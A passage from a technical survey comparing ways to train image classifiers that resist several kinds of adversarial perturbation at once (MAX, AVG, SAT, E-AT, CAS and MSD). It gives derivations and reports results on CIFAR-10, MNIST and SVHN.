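Xiao and colleagues express this difference through a constant β, which limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights move. A smaller β permits larger training steps. In their analysis, β for AVG is the mean of the values for the three norms, while β for MAX is the largest of the three. The derivation assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the input near each image, which may not hold for neural networks. It also treats the union as a single convex ball. The analysis probably understates the roughness of MAX, because a maximum of smooth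 functions generally has a kink where two of them tie, and the gradient jumps there, so no finite β can limit its change.

A linear model, which Xiao and colleagues also use as an illustration, shows which attacks MAX would ignore. If θ has one weight per pixel value, a perturbation can shift the model's output by at most

- $\epsilon_\infty\sum_j|\theta_j|$ for L-infinity,
- $\epsilon_2\sqrt{\sum_j\theta_j^2}$ for L2,
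- $\epsilon_1\max_j|\theta_j|$ for L1.

MAX penalises only the largest of these shifts, while AVG penalises all three. If the model gives a weight of 1 to each of $k$ pixel values and ignores the rest, the shifts at the usual CIFAR-10 radii are $8k/255$ for the L-infinity attack, $0.5\sqrt k$ for L2 and 12 for L1. The L1 attack is the strongest for $k$ up to 382, and the L-infinity attack beyond that.

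The L2 attack never has the largest effect on a linear model at these radii, whatever the weights. Write $s=\sum_j|\theta_j|$ and $t=\max_j|\theta_j|$. The L2 shift is at most $0.5\sqrt{st}$, because $\sum_j\theta_j^2\le st$. The larger of the other two shifts is at least their geometric mean, which is $\sqrt{12\cdot 8/255}\,\sqrt{st}\approx0.61\sqrt{st}$. MAX would therefore never train a linear model on L2 perturbations, and omitting them would do no harm, whereas a third of the attacks under AVG would be L2. This calculation ignores the limits on pixel values, and neural networks are not linear, so an L2 attack can be the strongest on a real network.

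The radii and step sizes affect how much MAX trains on each attack, because they influence which attack is strongest. Maini and colleagues tuned the step sizes by trying 24 combinations for each of MAX, AVG and MSD, training for 15 epochs each time. Their best MAX and AVG networks on CIFAR-10 were trained with an L2 radius of 0.3, although the radius to be defended was 0.5. On MNIST, they stopped the MAX run after four epochs because further training biased the network towards L-infinity robustness.

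Even the exact MAX objective covers only attackers who use one perturbation type at a time, but an attacker can also mix types. Tramèr and Boneh tested attacks that mix two types, using a fraction β of one radius and 1 − β of the other. They proved that, against a linear classifier, mixing two norms gains the attacker nothing over choosing the better one. This nearly held for a CIFAR-10 network trained with MAX against L1 and L-infinity, which had an accuracy of 61.1% when the attacker chose one norm and 58.0% when the attacker mixed them. Mixing L-infinity changes with small rotations and shifts of the image was much more effective, cutting the accuracy of the corresponding MAX networks from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

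### How the two compared in 2019

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks with both objectives. On MNIST, they trained the small convolutional network of Mądry and colleagues for ten epochs against L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations at the usual radii. On CIFAR-10, they trained a wide residual network, which is much larger, for about 205 epochs against L1 and L-infinity perturbations at their easier radii.

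On both datasets they also trained networks against both L-infinity perturbations and rotation-translations, which turn the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. The training attack tried ten random rotation-translations per image and kept the worst. The evaluation tried all the small rotations and translations.

They tested each network on 1,000 images. For the norms they ran several attacks with up to 40 restarts, including gradient-free ones.

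They compared the results with the accuracy a network would have if joint training did not reduce accuracy. Such a network would match the best single-type network under each type of attack, and its mistakes would overlap as much as possible. Its union accuracy would then equal the lowest of the single-type accuracies. For L1 and L-infinity on CIFAR-10, these are 66.2% and 71.0%, so the union accuracy would be 66.2%. The last column of the table gives this value for all four settings.

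| Dataset and attacks | Best network trained on one type | AVG | MAX | If nothing were lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: L1, L2, L-infinity | 6.8% | 49.9% | 52.4% | 71.8% |
| MNIST: L-infinity, rotation-translation | 0.2% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10: L1, L-infinity | 53.1% | 59.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10: L-infinity, rotation-translation | 8.7% | 65.2% | 65.7% | 71.0% |

Training on several perturbation types helps. The gain is smallest for L1 and L-infinity on CIFAR-10, where the network trained on L1 alone already reached 53.1%.

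MAX had a higher union accuracy than AVG in all four settings, but only by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points. With 1,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.6 points, and results would also vary between training runs. If the two objectives were equally good, one of them would still score higher in all four settings one time in eight. These experiments are therefore only weak evidence that MAX yields a higher union accuracy.

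The gap to the last column is larger, at about 5 points in both CIFAR-10 settings, 8 for rotation-translations on MNIST, and 19 for the three norms on MNIST, where gradient masking was part of the cause. Some gap is expected if the perturbation types compete for features, as in Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, but two of their observations suggest that this competition isn't the whole explanation.

The MAX and AVG networks on CIFAR-10 reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so they had enough capacity to fit the training data, but what they learned didn't carry over fully to new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may memorise more because they fail to find features that resist both attacks. A better optimiser for either objective wouldn't obviously help, since there was little left to gain on the training images.

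On CIFAR-10, rotating or shifting an image leaves black pixels at its edges, so rotation-translation attacks are easy to recognise. A simple rule could send images with black edges to the network trained on rotation-translations and all others to the network trained on L-infinity. This would give the best possible average accuracy, about 77%, although not necessarily the best union accuracy. The AVG network reached only 73.0%, even though AVG targets the average. Tramèr and Boneh see training's failure to find the better solution as a possible hint of a limitation in adversarial training.

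### Learning how much weight each attack gets

MAX gives the strongest attack a weight of 1 and the others 0, while AVG gives each of the three attacks a weight of 1/3. Several groups have tried weights that change during training.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, connect MAX and AVG through a single parameter γ. The attacker chooses not only the perturbations but also the weights $w_p$, which must be non-negative and add up to 1. A penalty discourages weights that are far from equal:

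$$\min_\theta\frac1m\sum_i\max_{w}\Big(\sum_p w_pL_{i,p}(\theta)-\frac\gamma2\sum_p\big(w_p-\tfrac13\big)^2\Big).$$

With γ = 0, the optimal weights put everything on the highest loss, which gives MAX. Wang and colleagues argue that such all-or-nothing weights make training unstable and that the classifier generalises less well to the other attacks. As γ grows, the weights approach one third each, which gives AVG. The optimal weights for the cat and the ship are as follows.

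| Scheme | Cat (L-infinity, L2, L1) | Ship (L-infinity, L2, L1) |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0, or MAX | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| γ = 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.37, 0.17, 0.47 |
| γ = 3 | 0.63, 0.23, 0.13 | 0.34, 0.28, 0.38 |
| γ very large, or AVG | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

The scheme gives all the weight to one attack whenever its loss exceeds the next highest by at least γ. With γ = 1, it behaves like MAX on the cat image, where one attack is clearly the strongest, and more like AVG on the ship image, where the losses are close.

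The training algorithm approaches these weights gradually. After each update of the network, it takes several attack steps. Each step moves the perturbations in all norms and also changes the attack weights by

$$w\leftarrow\mathrm{proj}\Big(w+\beta\big(L-\gamma(w-\tfrac13)\big)\Big),$$

where $L$ is the list of current losses and β is now a step size. The projection works much like the one onto the L1 ball and keeps the weights non-negative with a sum of 1. Starting from equal weights, with β = 0.1 and γ = 3, one step changes the cat's weights to 0.42, 0.30 and 0.27. Wang and colleagues knew of no general proof that this procedure converges when it is used to train a network.

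They tested it on MNIST against L-infinity at radius 0.2 and L2 at radius 2, using a small multilayer perceptron (a plain network without convolutions) and a small LeNet (an early convolutional design). The learned weights gave the perceptron a union accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 72.2% for AVG. For LeNet, the figures were 84.8% and 84.3%. LeNet reached 84.1% when trained on L2 alone, so joint training added little in this setting.

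An extra term that made the attacks more likely to point in different directions helped more than the learned weights. AVG rose to 74.1% and 85.4% with this term, and the learned weights then added at most 0.2 points. The comparison doesn't include a plain MAX network, so it doesn't show whether softening the maximum is better than using it directly.

A related problem gives more evidence that the weights should keep changing. In *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (final version 2021), Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that fools four MNIST classifiers at once. They succeeded on 48.2% of images with equal weights on the four classifiers and on 90.2% with learned weights. When they instead fixed the weights from the start at the average final values of the learned weights, they succeeded on 77.8%. Good fixed weights achieved most of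 the gain, but adjusting them during the search added another 12 points. This result may not carry over to training a network, because the network changes too.

Awasthi, Yu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces* (2021), learn one set of weights for the whole dataset. They minimise the largest of the average losses per attack type,

$$\min_\theta\max_p\frac1m\sum_iL_{i,p}(\theta).$$

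The maximum is now outside the sum over images, so the objective targets the lowest per-norm accuracy instead of the union accuracy. Its value lies between AVG and MAX. In the example, the average losses are 1.45 for L-infinity and 0.75 for each of the other two norms, so the objective is 1.45, compared with 0.98 for AVG and 1.5 for MAX. A network can achieve a low value of this objective and still have a low union accuracy if each attack succeeds on different images.

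After each round of training, the weights change by the rule

$$w_p\leftarrow w_p\,e^{\eta L_p},$$

where $L_p$ is the average loss under attack $p$ and η sets the speed. If the weights start equal and η = 1, the example's losses give L-infinity half of the total weight and the other norms a quarter each. If the losses stayed the same for another round, the share of L-infinity would rise to two thirds. Unlike the rule with γ, this one has no pull back towards equal weights. An attack loses its share only when its loss falls below the others.

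Awasthi and colleagues proved a guarantee for this rule, assuming a method that can minimise any weighted sum of the losses to within an error $e$. After enough rounds, a network picked at random from all the rounds has an expected loss on every attack type that exceeds the best possible worst-case loss by at most $e$ plus a chosen tolerance. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attack types. No known method gives such an error bound for deep networks, so the theorem is a reason to use the rule but doesn't guarantee a trained classifier's performance.

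The practical version saves computation by training each batch on a single attack type, drawn using the weights as probabilities. Every few epochs, it measures the loss for each attack type on held-out images and updates the weights. The final network's parameters are the average of those from the last few rounds.

Awasthi and colleagues tested this on six attack types, formed by applying each of the three norms to the image's pixels and to its discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. They compared it with two simpler rules. The greedy rule trains on whichever attack had the highest loss at the last check, and round robin cycles through the attacks in a fixed order.

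| Rule | Union accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Union accuracy, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 32.0 ± 4.6% | 12.3 ± 9.8% |
| Round robin | 29.7 ± 1.4% | 3.7 ± 5.0% |
| Learned weights, last network | 33.2 ± 6.0% | 35.3 ± 4.5% |
| Learned weights, average of last three | 36.2 ± 1.9% | 35.9 ± 6.7% |

On CIFAR-10, much of the advantage comes from averaging the last three networks, which wasn't done for the simpler rules. Without it, the lead over the greedy rule is 1.2 points, far less than the variation between results. On MNIST the learned weights do clearly better, but partly because the simpler rules were so unstable. The greedy rule's accuracy on unaltered digits was 77 ± 38%, so some runs must have failed almost completely. Awasthi and colleagues explain that the greedy rule neglects an attack that is nearly as strong as the strongest one. This supports the argument against all-or-nothing weights,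 although the greedy rule keeps the same attack for several epochs, while MAX chooses one for each image every time. Awasthi and colleagues didn't compare their method with MAX or AVG, which they considered to require too much computation for six attacks.

All these rules give more weight to attacks with a higher loss. Xiao and colleagues do the opposite. They start from AVG and give each norm its own step size,

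$$\alpha_p=\alpha\,\frac{L_1+L_2+L_\infty}{3L_p}.$$

With the average losses from the example, the multiplier of α is 0.68 for L-infinity and 1.31 for each of the other two norms. The reasoning is that a norm whose loss changes more abruptly needs smaller steps. How abruptly the loss changes is hard to measure, so the method uses the loss itself as a rough estimate.

They trained five networks per scheme on CIFAR-10 and tested them at the usual radii. CIFAR-100 is a similar dataset with 100 classes.

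| Scheme | Union, CIFAR-10 | Average, CIFAR-10 | Union, CIFAR-100 | Average, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 43.3 ± 0.6% | 56.9% | 24.3 ± 0.7% | 33.7% |
| MAX | 46.1 ± 0.4% | 54.8% | 25.0 ± 0.4% | 32.4% |
| Weights that fall with the loss | 46.1 ± 0.3% | 59.2% | 25.3 ± 0.2% | 35.4% |

MAX and AVG each beat the other on the measure it targets. The reweighted version of AVG matched MAX on union accuracy and beat both on average accuracy, although it gave the least weight to the attack with the highest loss.

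The accuracy gains may come from larger training steps rather than a better balance between the norms. The three multipliers always average at least 1 (1.10 in the example), so the rule makes the steps larger overall. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose under every norm, including L-infinity, where accuracy was lowest and the rule presumably reduced the step. An AVG network with a higher learning rate would be a useful control. Xiao and colleagues tested with the L1 attack of Maini and colleagues, which is weaker than L1-APGD, so the true accuracies are probably lower for all the schemes.

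### Why the cost grows with the number of attacks

Nearly all the computation in adversarial training goes into the attacks. Each PGD step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient, which is about as much work as an ordinary weight update on the same batch. Training against one norm with a ten-step attack therefore takes about 11 times as much computation per batch as ordinary training, with ten parts for the attack and one for the update.

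With three ten-step attacks, MAX takes 30 units for the attacks and one for the update, plus a little for comparing the losses. This is about 2.8 times as much computation as training on a single norm. AVG takes 33 units, exactly three times as much as a single norm, because it updates on all three versions. Croce and Hein similarly estimate that MAX takes nearly three times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training, and that AVG takes about as much as MAX. Longer attacks increase the total, and with the CIFAR-10 settings of Maini and colleagues, the attacks alone take 140 units per update.

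Each additional perturbation type requires another complete attack, so computation grows linearly with the number of types. Because the attacks are independent, they can run in parallel on several processors, which shortens training time but doesn't reduce the total computation. The sampled scheme of Awasthi and colleagues avoids most of the increase. It took 9.5 hours for six attack types on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.7 hours for the pixel L-infinity attack alone.

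Avoiding the linear growth while still searching every ball for every image would require an efficient search over the whole union. Tramèr and Boneh thought this might be hard for sets that barely overlap, such as the L1 and L-infinity balls. Others had reduced the computation needed to train against one norm by updating the network's weights during the attack, but Tramèr and Boneh saw no clear way to extend this to several perturbation types, since attacks for some of them, such as rotations, don't use PGD.

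## Training on one randomly chosen attack per step

Most of the computation in MAX and AVG goes into running three attacks per image. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2021) proposed SAT to avoid this. For each batch, SAT picks one of the three norms with equal probability, runs only that norm's attack and updates the weights using the attacked images.

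They conjecture that training has to cover all the perturbation types over time but needn't use them all at once. They also claim that choosing the attack at random keeps the network from overfitting to one type.

### SAT follows the AVG gradient on average

Write $g_p$ for the weight gradient on a batch attacked in norm $p$. SAT uses one of the three gradients, and with the weights held fixed its expected value is

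$$\mathbb E[g_{\mathrm{SAT}}]=\tfrac13 g_1+\tfrac13 g_2+\tfrac13 g_\infty=g_{\mathrm{AVG}}.$$

SAT therefore minimises the AVG objective with less computation but more noise, much as training on batches does for the loss on the whole dataset. It picks each attack without regard to which has the highest loss, so it doesn't target the worst case.

Take a single image and a network with one weight. Suppose the gradient is 3 under the L-infinity attack, 1 under L2 and −1 under L1. AVG always uses their mean, which is 1. SAT uses 3, 1 or −1, with the same mean and a variance of

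$$\frac{(3-1)^2+(1-1)^2+(-1-1)^2}{3}=\frac83,$$

or a standard deviation of about 1.63. One SAT update in three moves the weight in the direction that raises the average loss. MAX would use 3 whenever the L-infinity loss was the highest, and −1 whenever the L1 loss was.

Over many updates the noise partly cancels. If the gradients stayed the same, 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.01 would lower the weight by 1 under AVG and by 1 ± 0.16 under SAT. In practice the gradients change as the weight moves, so the two schemes can reach different final weights.

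The noise also limits the learning rate. If the average loss has curvature $c$, an update with gradient $g$ and learning rate η changes it by about

$$-\eta g+\tfrac12 c\,\eta^2g^2.$$

AVG has $g=1$ and lowers the average loss for any η below $2/c$. Under SAT the mean of $g$ is still 1, but the mean of $g^2$ is 11/3, so the expected loss falls only if η is below about $0.55/c$. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar expansion to argue that drawing the same attack several times in a row can move the weights too far from a region where the network resists the other attacks.

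### Drawing for each batch or for each image

All images in a SAT batch share one randomly drawn norm, so a larger batch doesn't necessarily reduce the noise from drawing it. If all 128 images in a batch had gradients of 3, 1 and −1 for the three norms, the batch gradient would still be 3, 1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 1.63. Drawing a norm separately for each image would reduce the standard deviation to $1.63/\sqrt{128}\approx0.14$ without changing the mean. The limit on the learning rate would rise to about $1.96/c$, almost the same as for AVG.

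This is the most favourable case for separate draws. If half the images had gradients of 3, 1 and −1 and the other half had −1, 1 and 3, the batch gradient would be 1 under every norm. A single draw per batch would add no noise, while separate draws would still add 0.14. Separate draws help when the gradient under a given norm points in much the same direction for most images. That seems likely, since networks trained on one norm specialise in it.

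If SAT draws an attack separately for each image, its gradient can be less noisy than AVG's for the same amount of computation, because SAT can attack about three times as many images. Let $V$ be the variance of the AVG gradient from image to image, and $W$ the average variance between the three attacks on one image. The variance of the batch gradient is $V/m$ for AVG on $m$ images and $(V+W)/3m$ for SAT on $3m$ images. SAT has the lower variance if $W<2V$, which in the example requires $V>4/3$.

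Drawing an attack separately for each image doesn't increase the number of attack steps per image, but the implementation has to split each batch into three groups and attack each group separately. SAT and the variants described below all draw one attack per batch.

### What SAT achieved on its own

Madaan and colleagues trained a wide residual network for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. The training attacks took 10 steps for L-infinity and L2, and 20 for L1. The L-infinity and L2 radii were the usual ones for CIFAR-10, but the L1 radius was the easier 2000/255. The table compares SAT alone with their AVG and MAX networks.

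| Dataset and scheme | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union | Average | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SAT | 35.1% | 66.9% | 61.8% | 35.0% | 54.6% | 5.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10, AVG | 34.1% | 65.7% | 61.3% | 34.1% | 53.7% | 16.9 hours |
| CIFAR-10, MAX | 39.9% | 64.5% | 57.9% | 39.7% | 54.1% | 16.3 hours |
| SVHN, SAT | 26.2% | 63.2% | 64.4% | 26.2% | 51.0% | 7.6 hours |
| SVHN, AVG | 21.5% | 56.1% | 61.2% | 20.4% | 45.9% | 24.1 hours |
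| SVHN, MAX | 28.8% | 56.3% | 48.9% | 28.8% | 44.7% | 22.7 hours |

On CIFAR-10, SAT and AVG differed by at most 1.2 points under any norm, as one would predict from SAT's expected gradient. SAT's union accuracy was 4.7 points below MAX's. On SVHN, SAT did clearly better than AVG but again had a lower union accuracy than MAX. The SVHN comparison with MAX is harder to interpret because MAX was sensitive to the learning rate there, and Madaan and colleagues lowered the maximum rate from 0.21 to 0.01.

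They conclude that SAT alone saves time but "does not improve the adversarial robustness". That is fair when SAT is compared with MAX, but SAT did at least as well as AVG on both datasets and took about a third as long.

The L1 accuracies are probably too high, because the evaluation used SLIDE, EAD and random black and white pixels instead of the stronger L1-APGD. This should hardly affect the union accuracies, since the L-infinity attacks determine nearly all of them, and those attacks included AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

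On CIFAR-10, training on a single norm took 4.5 hours for L-infinity, 3.7 for L2 and 8.1 for L1. SAT took 5.5 hours, close to the mean of these times (5.4), and MAX took 16.3, which equals their sum. SAT can therefore take longer than training on L-infinity alone if the L1 attack has more steps.

The paper's main results come from a larger method that adds two components to SAT. One is a consistency loss, which penalises the network for giving different predictions on the original image, the attacked image and a noisy copy. The other is a small network that learns to generate the noise, which would otherwise be random.

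| Components | Union, CIFAR-10 | Union, SVHN | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 35.0% | 26.2% | 86.6% |
| SAT and consistency loss | 40.6% | 31.1% | 80.3% |
| SAT, consistency loss and learned noise | 41.4% | 34.2% | 81.7% |

The full method beats MAX on union accuracy on both datasets and takes 8.4 and 11.9 hours. Its advantage comes from the added components. On CIFAR-10, the gain comes mostly from the consistency loss, and accuracy on unaltered images drops by about five points.

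### Testing the two claims

Drawing one norm at random for each batch covers all three norms. With 128 images per batch, a CIFAR-10 epoch has 391 batches, and each norm is drawn about 130 times, give or take 9. The chance that a given norm is missing from a particular run of ten batches is less than 2%.

Wang, Wei and colleagues ran a harder test of whether such coverage is enough, with 21 attacks instead of three. They used one attack for each of the three norms and 18 other alterations, such as fog, blur and JPEG compression. They took networks already trained against one norm, fine-tuned them for ten epochs and repeated each experiment five times. They compared SAT with AVG and with a fixed rotation through the attacks. The table gives the weighted average accuracy under all 21 attacks. The three norms carry half the total weight on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while snow, blur and fog carry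 half on SVHN.

| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Mean training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 51.4 ± 0.4% | 27.5 ± 0.5% | 55.9 ± 0.7% | 40 minutes |
| Fixed rotation | 51.2 ± 0.2% | 27.1 ± 0.3% | 53.0 ± 0.5% | 40 minutes |
| AVG | 51.5 ± 0.2% | 27.4 ± 0.3% | 56.3 ± 0.4% | 13.1 hours |

SAT and AVG are within half a point of each other in average accuracy on every dataset, although AVG took about 20 times as long. This is good evidence that covering the attacks over time is enough for a high average accuracy. The comparison doesn't measure union accuracy, on which MAX did better in Madaan and colleagues' experiments.

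The claim about overfitting mixes two possible causes, the variety of attacks and their random order. Variety clearly matters, because when Madaan and colleagues trained a network on L1 attacks alone, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80.7% under L1 attacks and 0% under each of the other norms. But AVG also avoids this failure, and it doesn't choose norms at random.

Comparing SAT with the fixed rotation isolates the effect of random order. SAT was clearly better only on SVHN. Averaged over just the three norms, the rotation was very slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 (53.9% against 53.8%) and CIFAR-100 (28.8% against 28.7%). Wang, Wei and colleagues suggest that a network may overfit to a fixed sequence of attacks. This could explain the SVHN result, but there is little sign of such overfitting on the other two datasets.

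Random draws also don't prevent overfitting later in training. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* drew an L1 or L-infinity attack for each CIFAR-10 batch over 100 epochs. A small residual network trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent had a union accuracy of 40.4% at its best checkpoint and 35.1% at the end. In a larger network trained with the newer Muon optimiser, L1 accuracy fell from 47.7% at the best checkpoint to 11.1% at the end, even though training still included L1 attacks. L-infinity accuracy fell only from 40.0% to 37.9%.

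### Drawing the weaker norm more often

The attack can be drawn with unequal probabilities. If norm $p$ has probability $\pi_p$, the expected gradient is $\sum_p\pi_pg_p$. With fixed probabilities, this is the gradient of a weighted average of the losses. To move towards the worst-case objective, training has to raise the probabilities of the norms under which the network does badly.

Even then, drawing one attack per batch can't reproduce MAX, which uses the strongest attack on each image. In the earlier example, the L-infinity attack was strongest on the cat and the L1 attack was strongest on the ship, so either draw gives one of the images a weaker attack. Putting all the probability on the norm with the highest average loss leads to the objective of Awasthi and colleagues, which uses the worst norm over the dataset rather than the worst attack on each image.

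Extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), which Croce and Hein proposed in 2022, goes part of the way. It draws only L1 or L-infinity, with probability

$$\pi_p=\frac{e_p}{e_1+e_\infty},$$

where $e_p$ is a running average of the share of training images that the network misclassifies under norm $p$. The errors come from batches that training has already attacked, so the rule needs no extra attacks.

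Croce and Hein leave out L2 because an L2 attack is never the strongest on a linear classifier at the usual CIFAR-10 radii. They calculate that a linear classifier robust to L1 and L-infinity also withstands L2 perturbations up to a radius of about 0.6, and conjecture that this holds approximately for neural networks.

The bias toward the attack with the higher error is mild and fades as the errors even out. For example, one network had test accuracies of 48.1% under L-infinity and 7.7% under L1 before fine-tuning. If its training errors were similar, E-AT would start by drawing L1 with probability $92.3/(51.9+92.3)$, or 64%. After three epochs the accuracies were 44.3% and 48.7%, which would give L-infinity a probability of 52%.

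The rule shifts the objective towards the worse norm. If the loss equalled the error, the expected update would point along $e_1\nabla e_1+e_\infty\nabla e_\infty$, which is the gradient of half the sum of the squared errors. Squaring penalises a high error more than averaging does, but less than taking the maximum. Real training uses the cross-entropy loss, so this analysis is only a guide.

Croce and Hein measured the effect by comparing E-AT with a uniform random choice between the same two norms. The table shows union accuracy on CIFAR-10 after three epochs of fine-tuning, over five random seeds, with SAT for reference.

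| Norm used in the original training | SAT, three norms | L1 or L-infinity, uniform | L1 or L-infinity, by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 41.0 ± 0.3% | 42.2 ± 0.3% | 42.2 ± 0.8% |
| L2 | 37.2 ± 0.4% | 38.9 ± 0.8% | 39.4 ± 0.7% |
| L1 | 38.2 ± 0.6% | 39.6 ± 0.5% | 40.3 ± 0.3% |

Leaving out L2 added 1.2 to 1.7 points, while weighting by error added at most 0.7. Leaving out L2 by itself raises the share of steps that use L-infinity, the hardest norm here, from a third to a half. Weighting by error made the clearest difference for the network first trained on L1, where L-infinity accuracy, the lower of the two, rose from 39.8% to 40.5% and L1 accuracy fell from 55.8% to 55.3%. Croce and Hein intend the weighting for short fine-tuning and find that a uniform draw or simple alternation works well when training from scratch.

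*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* uses the same two-norm draw but not the weighting. The probabilities don't depend on losses or errors, so the objective is an average over L1 and L-infinity. The results still support leaving out L2. The small residual network trained with stochastic gradient descent reached 64.9% accuracy under L2 attacks without training on them, compared with 65.5% for the same network trained on L2 alone. Its union accuracy was 40.4%, about twice the best single-norm result of 20.5%. Training the larger network took 52 hours, whether on both norms or on either one alone.

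The choice of optimiser made more difference than weighting by error did in E-AT. With AdamW, a common adaptive optimiser, the small network's best union accuracy was 36.5%. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, it was 12.0% with AdamW and 29.6% with stochastic gradient descent. These figures have no measure of variation between runs.

### Treating the choice as a bandit problem

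Calibrated adversarial sampling (CAS), a method by Wang, Wei and colleagues, treats each attack as an option in a multi-armed bandit problem. In such a problem, a player repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward for that option. The player has to balance picking options that have given high rewards against testing those that need more testing.

The reward for attack $v$ has two parts:

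$$R_v=-w_v\,b_v+\sum_{k\ne v}w_k\,s_{v,k}\,\log\frac{L_k^{\text{previous}}}{L_k^{\text{latest}}}.$$

The first part rewards progress against the attack itself. The term $b_v$ is the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of the loss over the attack's most recent batches, and $w_v$ is an importance weight the user sets. The second part credits the attack for changes in the other losses. For each other attack $k$, it compares the losses on the last two batches that used $k$, and $s_{v,k}$ is the share of the batches between those two that used $v$.

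Suppose the L-infinity loss fell from 2.0 to 1.8 between two L-infinity batches, with two L2 batches and one L1 batch in between. The logarithm of 2.0/1.8 is 0.105. With weights of 1, L2 gets a credit of 0.070 and L1 gets 0.035. These credits don't show whether the L2 batches or the L1 batch caused the fall, or whether the second L-infinity batch just contained easier images.

CAS then draws an attack with probability

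$$\pi_v\propto w_v\left(e^{\alpha R_v}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N_v}}\right),$$

where $N_v$ counts the draws of attack $v$ and $N$ counts all draws. The square root favours attacks that have had few draws. At the chosen setting of α = 10, the credit of 0.070 doubles the exponential term for L2.

This rule doesn't systematically move the objective towards the worst case, because it rewards falling losses, whatever their level. If the L-infinity loss is stuck at 2.0 while training on L2 cuts the L2 loss from 0.8 to 0.7, the first part of the reward favours L2. Once all the losses level off, the rewards approach zero and attacks are again drawn according to the user's weights, as in a weighted version of SAT. Wang, Wei and colleagues prove convergence to the minimum of a weighted average loss, assuming that the sampling frequencies stabilise and that the loss is strongly convex, which isn't true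 for neural networks.

In the 21-attack experiments, CAS had a weighted average accuracy of 51.8% on CIFAR-10, 28.0% on CIFAR-100 and 57.8% on SVHN, and took about as long as SAT. It beat SAT by 0.4, 0.5 and 1.9 points respectively, but only the SVHN difference is large compared with the variation between runs. Averaged over the three norms alone, CAS was 0.9 points worse than SAT on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 points better on CIFAR-100. The comparison reports only average accuracies, not union accuracies.

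Nearly all of the gain comes from crediting each attack for its effects on the others. Without this credit, accuracy fell to 51.4%, 27.5% and 55.8%, almost exactly the SAT results. Removing the bonus for rarely drawn attacks lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Raising α from 10 to 50 on CIFAR-10, which makes sampling follow the rewards more aggressively, lowered the average accuracy over L1, L2 and L-infinity from 52.9% to 50.6%.

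## Choosing the best norm at every attack step: multi steepest descent

SAT attacks each image in one randomly chosen norm, but the image may already be hard to attack in that norm. MSD also runs one attack per image, but at every iteration it tries a step in each norm and keeps the step that raises the loss most.

MSD has the same training objective as MAX. The two schemes differ only in how they search for the highest loss.

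### The algorithm

For one image $x$ with label $y$ and fixed network weights, the attack in the Maini and colleagues slides runs as follows:

1. Set the perturbation δ to zero or to a random starting point.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at $x+\delta$ with respect to the pixel values.
3. For each norm $p$, take that norm's step $v_p$ from δ and project the result onto that norm's ball. This gives three candidates, $\delta_p=P_p(\delta+v_p)$.
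4. Compute the loss at $x+\delta_\infty$, $x+\delta_2$ and $x+\delta_1$.
5. Replace δ with the candidate that has the highest loss.
6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 until the planned number of iterations is complete, then return δ.

Training then updates the weights on $x+\delta$, as it does against a single norm. The steps and projections are the same as in the single-norm attacks. The choice in line 5 is made separately for each image, so at the same iteration one image in a batch may take an L1 step while another takes an L-infinity step.

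All three candidates start from the same δ, so they share one gradient, and each iteration takes three forward passes and one backward pass. Croce and Hein estimate that MSD takes roughly twice as much computation as ordinary adversarial training, which is more than SAT and less than MAX.

After each iteration, δ lies in the ball of the norm chosen at that step. The network therefore always trains on a perturbation from one of the three balls, even if earlier steps used other norms.

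The current δ is not among the candidates, so the loss can fall from one iteration to the next, for example when all three steps overshoot a peak, and the last perturbation may not be the best one found. Storing the best perturbation so far and returning it instead takes almost no extra computation, because line 4 already computes the losses. The candidates also have to be within the valid pixel range before line 4, or one with invalid pixel values could be selected.

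MAX compares the norms only once, after finishing all three attacks. With 50 iterations per attack, it computes 150 gradients for each image and tries three sequences of 50 steps, one each in L-infinity, L2 and L1. MSD computes 50 gradients and follows a single sequence, which can switch norms at any iteration. There are $3^{50}$ such sequences, and MSD chooses one greedily, one step at a time.

### What decides which norm wins

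To first order, the steepest step of length $\alpha_p$ in each norm raises the loss by

- $\alpha_\infty\|g\|_1$ for L-infinity,
- $\alpha_2\|g\|_2$ for L2,
- $\alpha_1\|g\|_\infty$ for L1.

To first order, each step raises the loss by the step size times the dual norm of the gradient. Every pixel value with a nonzero gradient contributes to the increase from an L-infinity step, while only the gradient entry with the largest magnitude contributes to the increase from a pure L1 step.

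On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues used MSD steps of 0.003 for L-infinity, 0.02 for L2 and 1.0 for L1. The predicted rises for three simple gradients are:

| Gradient over the 3,072 pixel values | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries equal to $c$ | $9.2c$ | $1.1c$ | $1.0c$ |
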